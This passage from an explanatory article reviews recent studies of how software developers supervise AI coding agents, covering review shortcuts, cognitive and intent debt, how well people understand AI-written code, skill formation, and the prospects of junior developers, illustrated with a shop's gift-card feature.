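- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying shortcut, because that is where a developer is least likely to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

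Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as a necessary way to cope with more output than anyone can read. That's fair for a prototype, but less so for gift cards, which involve customers' money. The interviews can't show how many faults the shortcuts let through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

### What developers hand over and what they keep

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise the agents. The researchers compared the drawings with an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which a person plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result.

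Coding agents change several of these stages. The plan is already in plain language, so it also serves as the instruction, and developers mostly teach the agent after they have found something wrong. They also described waiting as a separate stage. Some used the time to plan the next task, and one sometimes watched YouTube. The learning stage changed most. Instead of only remembering a lesson, developers often wrote it into an instruction file for the agent. This saves them from repeating themselves, but their own skills may not improve.

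Park and colleagues then analysed 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, with 12,912 comments, to see how developers divide up the supervision itself:

| Arrangement | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to agents | One agent notices when another is stuck; a reviewer agent returns faults to the agent that wrote the code until none remain | The checks can run without the developer, once she has decided what they should cover |
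| Shared | Agents catch the obvious mistakes before a person reviews; a relay between two agents stops and alerts the developer if something looks odd | People and agents catch different kinds of errors |
| Kept by the developer | Small edits; changes the agent keeps getting wrong; some risky functions | Explaining the change takes longer than making it, or the developer wants to keep understanding the code |

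One developer periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Writing code is now one way this developer stays able to supervise the agent.

In the first 30 threads, the researchers marked 1,114 passages about supervision. About 33% concerned review, 7% monitoring and 4% fixing code by hand. This fits what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard, but it doesn't show how developers spend their time, because the researchers had picked threads with a lot of discussion of supervision and people tend to post about what gives them trouble. Neither study tested which habits lead to better software.

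### What expertise is still worth

In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the decisions about what to do.

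People who knew the subject got more out of each prompt. A typical novice prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert prompt. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

An expert here is someone who understands the task, whether or not she can program. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a script must enforce. The shop's bookkeeper might therefore direct the work on gift-card refunds better than a programmer who has never thought about them. Most of the advantage appeared between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes.

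### Less tedium and wider access

The same analysis contains some of the best evidence that agents open programming to more people. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a verified success rate within seven percentage points of software workers' rate. Managers did slightly better than software workers, though they may just be more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted.

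A successful session doesn't show that the program is safe to use. The bookkeeper can confirm that a refund goes back onto the gift card, but she is less likely to notice that anyone who guesses a card's number can spend its balance.

Agents also seem to remove some drudgery. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while data analysis and writing together roughly doubled to about 20%. Part of this change may come from new users who do different work. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), however, reports that the main bottleneck has moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo, which commissioned that survey, sells AI tools for finding the causes of faults, and Anthropic sells Claude Code, so both companies have a stake in their results.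 In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers reported a lighter workload, but 63% found at least five supervision tasks very demanding.

### Cognitive debt and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students whose product stalled in the eighth week of a course. Simple changes kept breaking other features. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

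Technical debt refers to shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey adds cognitive debt, the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt, the lack of a written record of the system's goals, limits and reasons.

Suppose an agent built the shop's gift cards so that the program stores each balance in two places. If nobody on the team knows this, the shop has cognitive debt, and the next change may update only one of the balances. If nobody wrote down why refunds go back onto the card, the shop has intent debt, and another agent may simplify refunds by sending them all to the customer's bank. The team can find the second balance by reading the code, but not the reason for the refund rule, so Storey recommends recording such reasons when people make the decision.

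AI may reduce technical debt by tidying code but increase the other two kinds of debt. Storey's warning signs include developers who are afraid to change the system, changes with surprising effects, and a system that only one person understands. Her remedies include decision records, tests that express what the software is for, and walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write. She warns against letting AI write explanations that nobody absorbs, because the team would then only appear to understand its system. She also suggests having an agent rebuild a feature in a different way to restore understanding, though this could backfire because the team would have another version to learn.

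Storey offers a way of thinking about the problem, with one classroom example and no measurements. Student teams could also lose track of their projects long before AI. The experiments so far have measured the narrower question of how well individuals know their own code.

### How well do people know code they didn't write?

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short function by hand and another with an AI chat. For a third, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each function, including a finished version of the third, and asked the participants, without prior warning, to find them.

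| How the participant knew the code | Faults found | Time per fault, adjusted for experience and task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Wrote it with an AI chat | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Had never seen it | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Programming with the chat took about 14.5 minutes instead of 24.7, and searching the resulting code for faults took only half a minute longer. In this study, the time saved seems to outweigh the loss of understanding, even allowing for the faults that people missed. That may not hold in real projects, because the functions were short and the participants had just finished them. Real faults often turn up months later, in systems with thousands of files, and a developer who merges an agent's pull request may know its code little better than the participants knew the third function.

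People may also not notice what they have missed. Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding, 18 gave both of their functions the same score. One said of the AI-assisted code, "That's a problem for my future self," and participants didn't test it noticeably more, although they had saved time they could have spent testing.

People who program with AI can remember less of their code days later. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students completed programming tasks with or without ChatGPT. Two days later, 41% of those who had used it couldn't recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others. The others had worked nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which gave them more to remember. Someone can also understand a program without remembering its exact lines.

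Careful review might close some of the gap. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on questions about their code, while six who sometimes accepted changes automatically by sending their next prompt averaged 62%. But the students who reviewed file by file also knew more about web programming to begin with. Even they scored below the average for students who had to write or adapt the code themselves, so reading code may not fully substitute for writing it.

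### Learning with AI help

A developer who relies on AI may never acquire programming skill, or may lose it, which is a more serious worry than knowing one program poorly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested the first possibility with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. Half of them had an AI chat that could write the full solution. On average, the group with AI wasn't significantly faster than the group without it, and scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz that everyone took without AI.

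The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own. If they are right, some of the tedious work that agents take over also teaches programmers to recognise bad code.

Results seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. Four participants handed over all the coding, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Another four kept asking the AI to fix or check their code, and they were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored the lowest, at 24%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more capable participants may simply have asked better questions.

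Other experiments have found gains as well as losses. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students, in which an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In another trial, with 211 people, those given access to an assistant later scored higher without it, and the gains were mostly among those who had asked it to explain things. Convenience may discourage such habits. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

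### Can someone who has stopped coding still judge code?

Experiments partly support the worry about oversight. People find fewer faults in code they wrote with AI, at least in short tasks, and they learn less about an unfamiliar tool if they leave the work to the AI. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether experienced developers gradually lose skills they already have. Fan concludes that current evidence can't show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. The trials that measure learning are small, and the very large records of everyday use don't measure it.

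It is also unclear how much coding skill a supervisor needs. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming understood the agent's code better. Anthropic's data suggest that knowing the problem matters more than being a programmer. Both can be true, because people with different knowledge notice different faults. The bookkeeper can see that a refund went to the wrong place, while a programmer can see that two purchases made at the same moment might both spend the same balance. The shop needs both kinds of knowledge, though not necessarily in one person.

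Engineering managers have long supervised programmers without writing much code themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect developers to move into a similar role, the "developer-manager", in which design and critique matter more than knowing a language's syntax. But a manager who spent years writing code can draw on that experience and ask programmers about details. If everyone on a team only directs agents, there may be no one who knows those details.

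The shop therefore has good reason to keep writing some code by hand, especially where faults are expensive. The developer could write the refund rule herself and leave the design of the gift-card page to an agent. Nobody has shown how much practice is enough, but a few hours a month would be an easy precaution.

### What happens to junior developers?

The gift-card page is the kind of small, well-defined task that a team would once have given its newest member. Agents are good at such tasks, so companies may have less reason to hire junior developers, and juniors may lose a way to learn. Fan cites two studies that found declines in junior hiring at companies that adopted AI. Those companies may differ from others in more than their use of AI, so the declines don't prove that AI caused them. They also don't show whether the juniors who are hired learn less.

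Agents can make it harder to tell who needs help. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, less skilled students using an agent produced first versions as accurate as those of more skilled students, but understood them less. This accuracy helps a junior developer contribute in her first week, but it also means her manager can't judge what she knows from the code she submits.

Tests without AI can reveal the difference. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces doesn't enforce limits on AI help, so Yao compared its records with the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. According to Fan's summary of the results, signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller gains in skill only for people who seemed to use it in place of practice. Yao's results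 are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI alongside practice and excluding those who used it instead. Contest puzzles are very different from ordinary programming, but an employer could do something similar by asking a junior developer to explain or change her code without help.

The shop could let its junior write the gift-card refunds, use the agent for explanations and comments, and explain the code to a colleague before merging it. Google Summer of Code brings newcomers into open-source projects, and *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) likewise argues that mentors matter more now that generative AI is disrupting that path. Senior developers are already short of time because they have more and more code to review, so the team will probably have to set some aside for mentoring.
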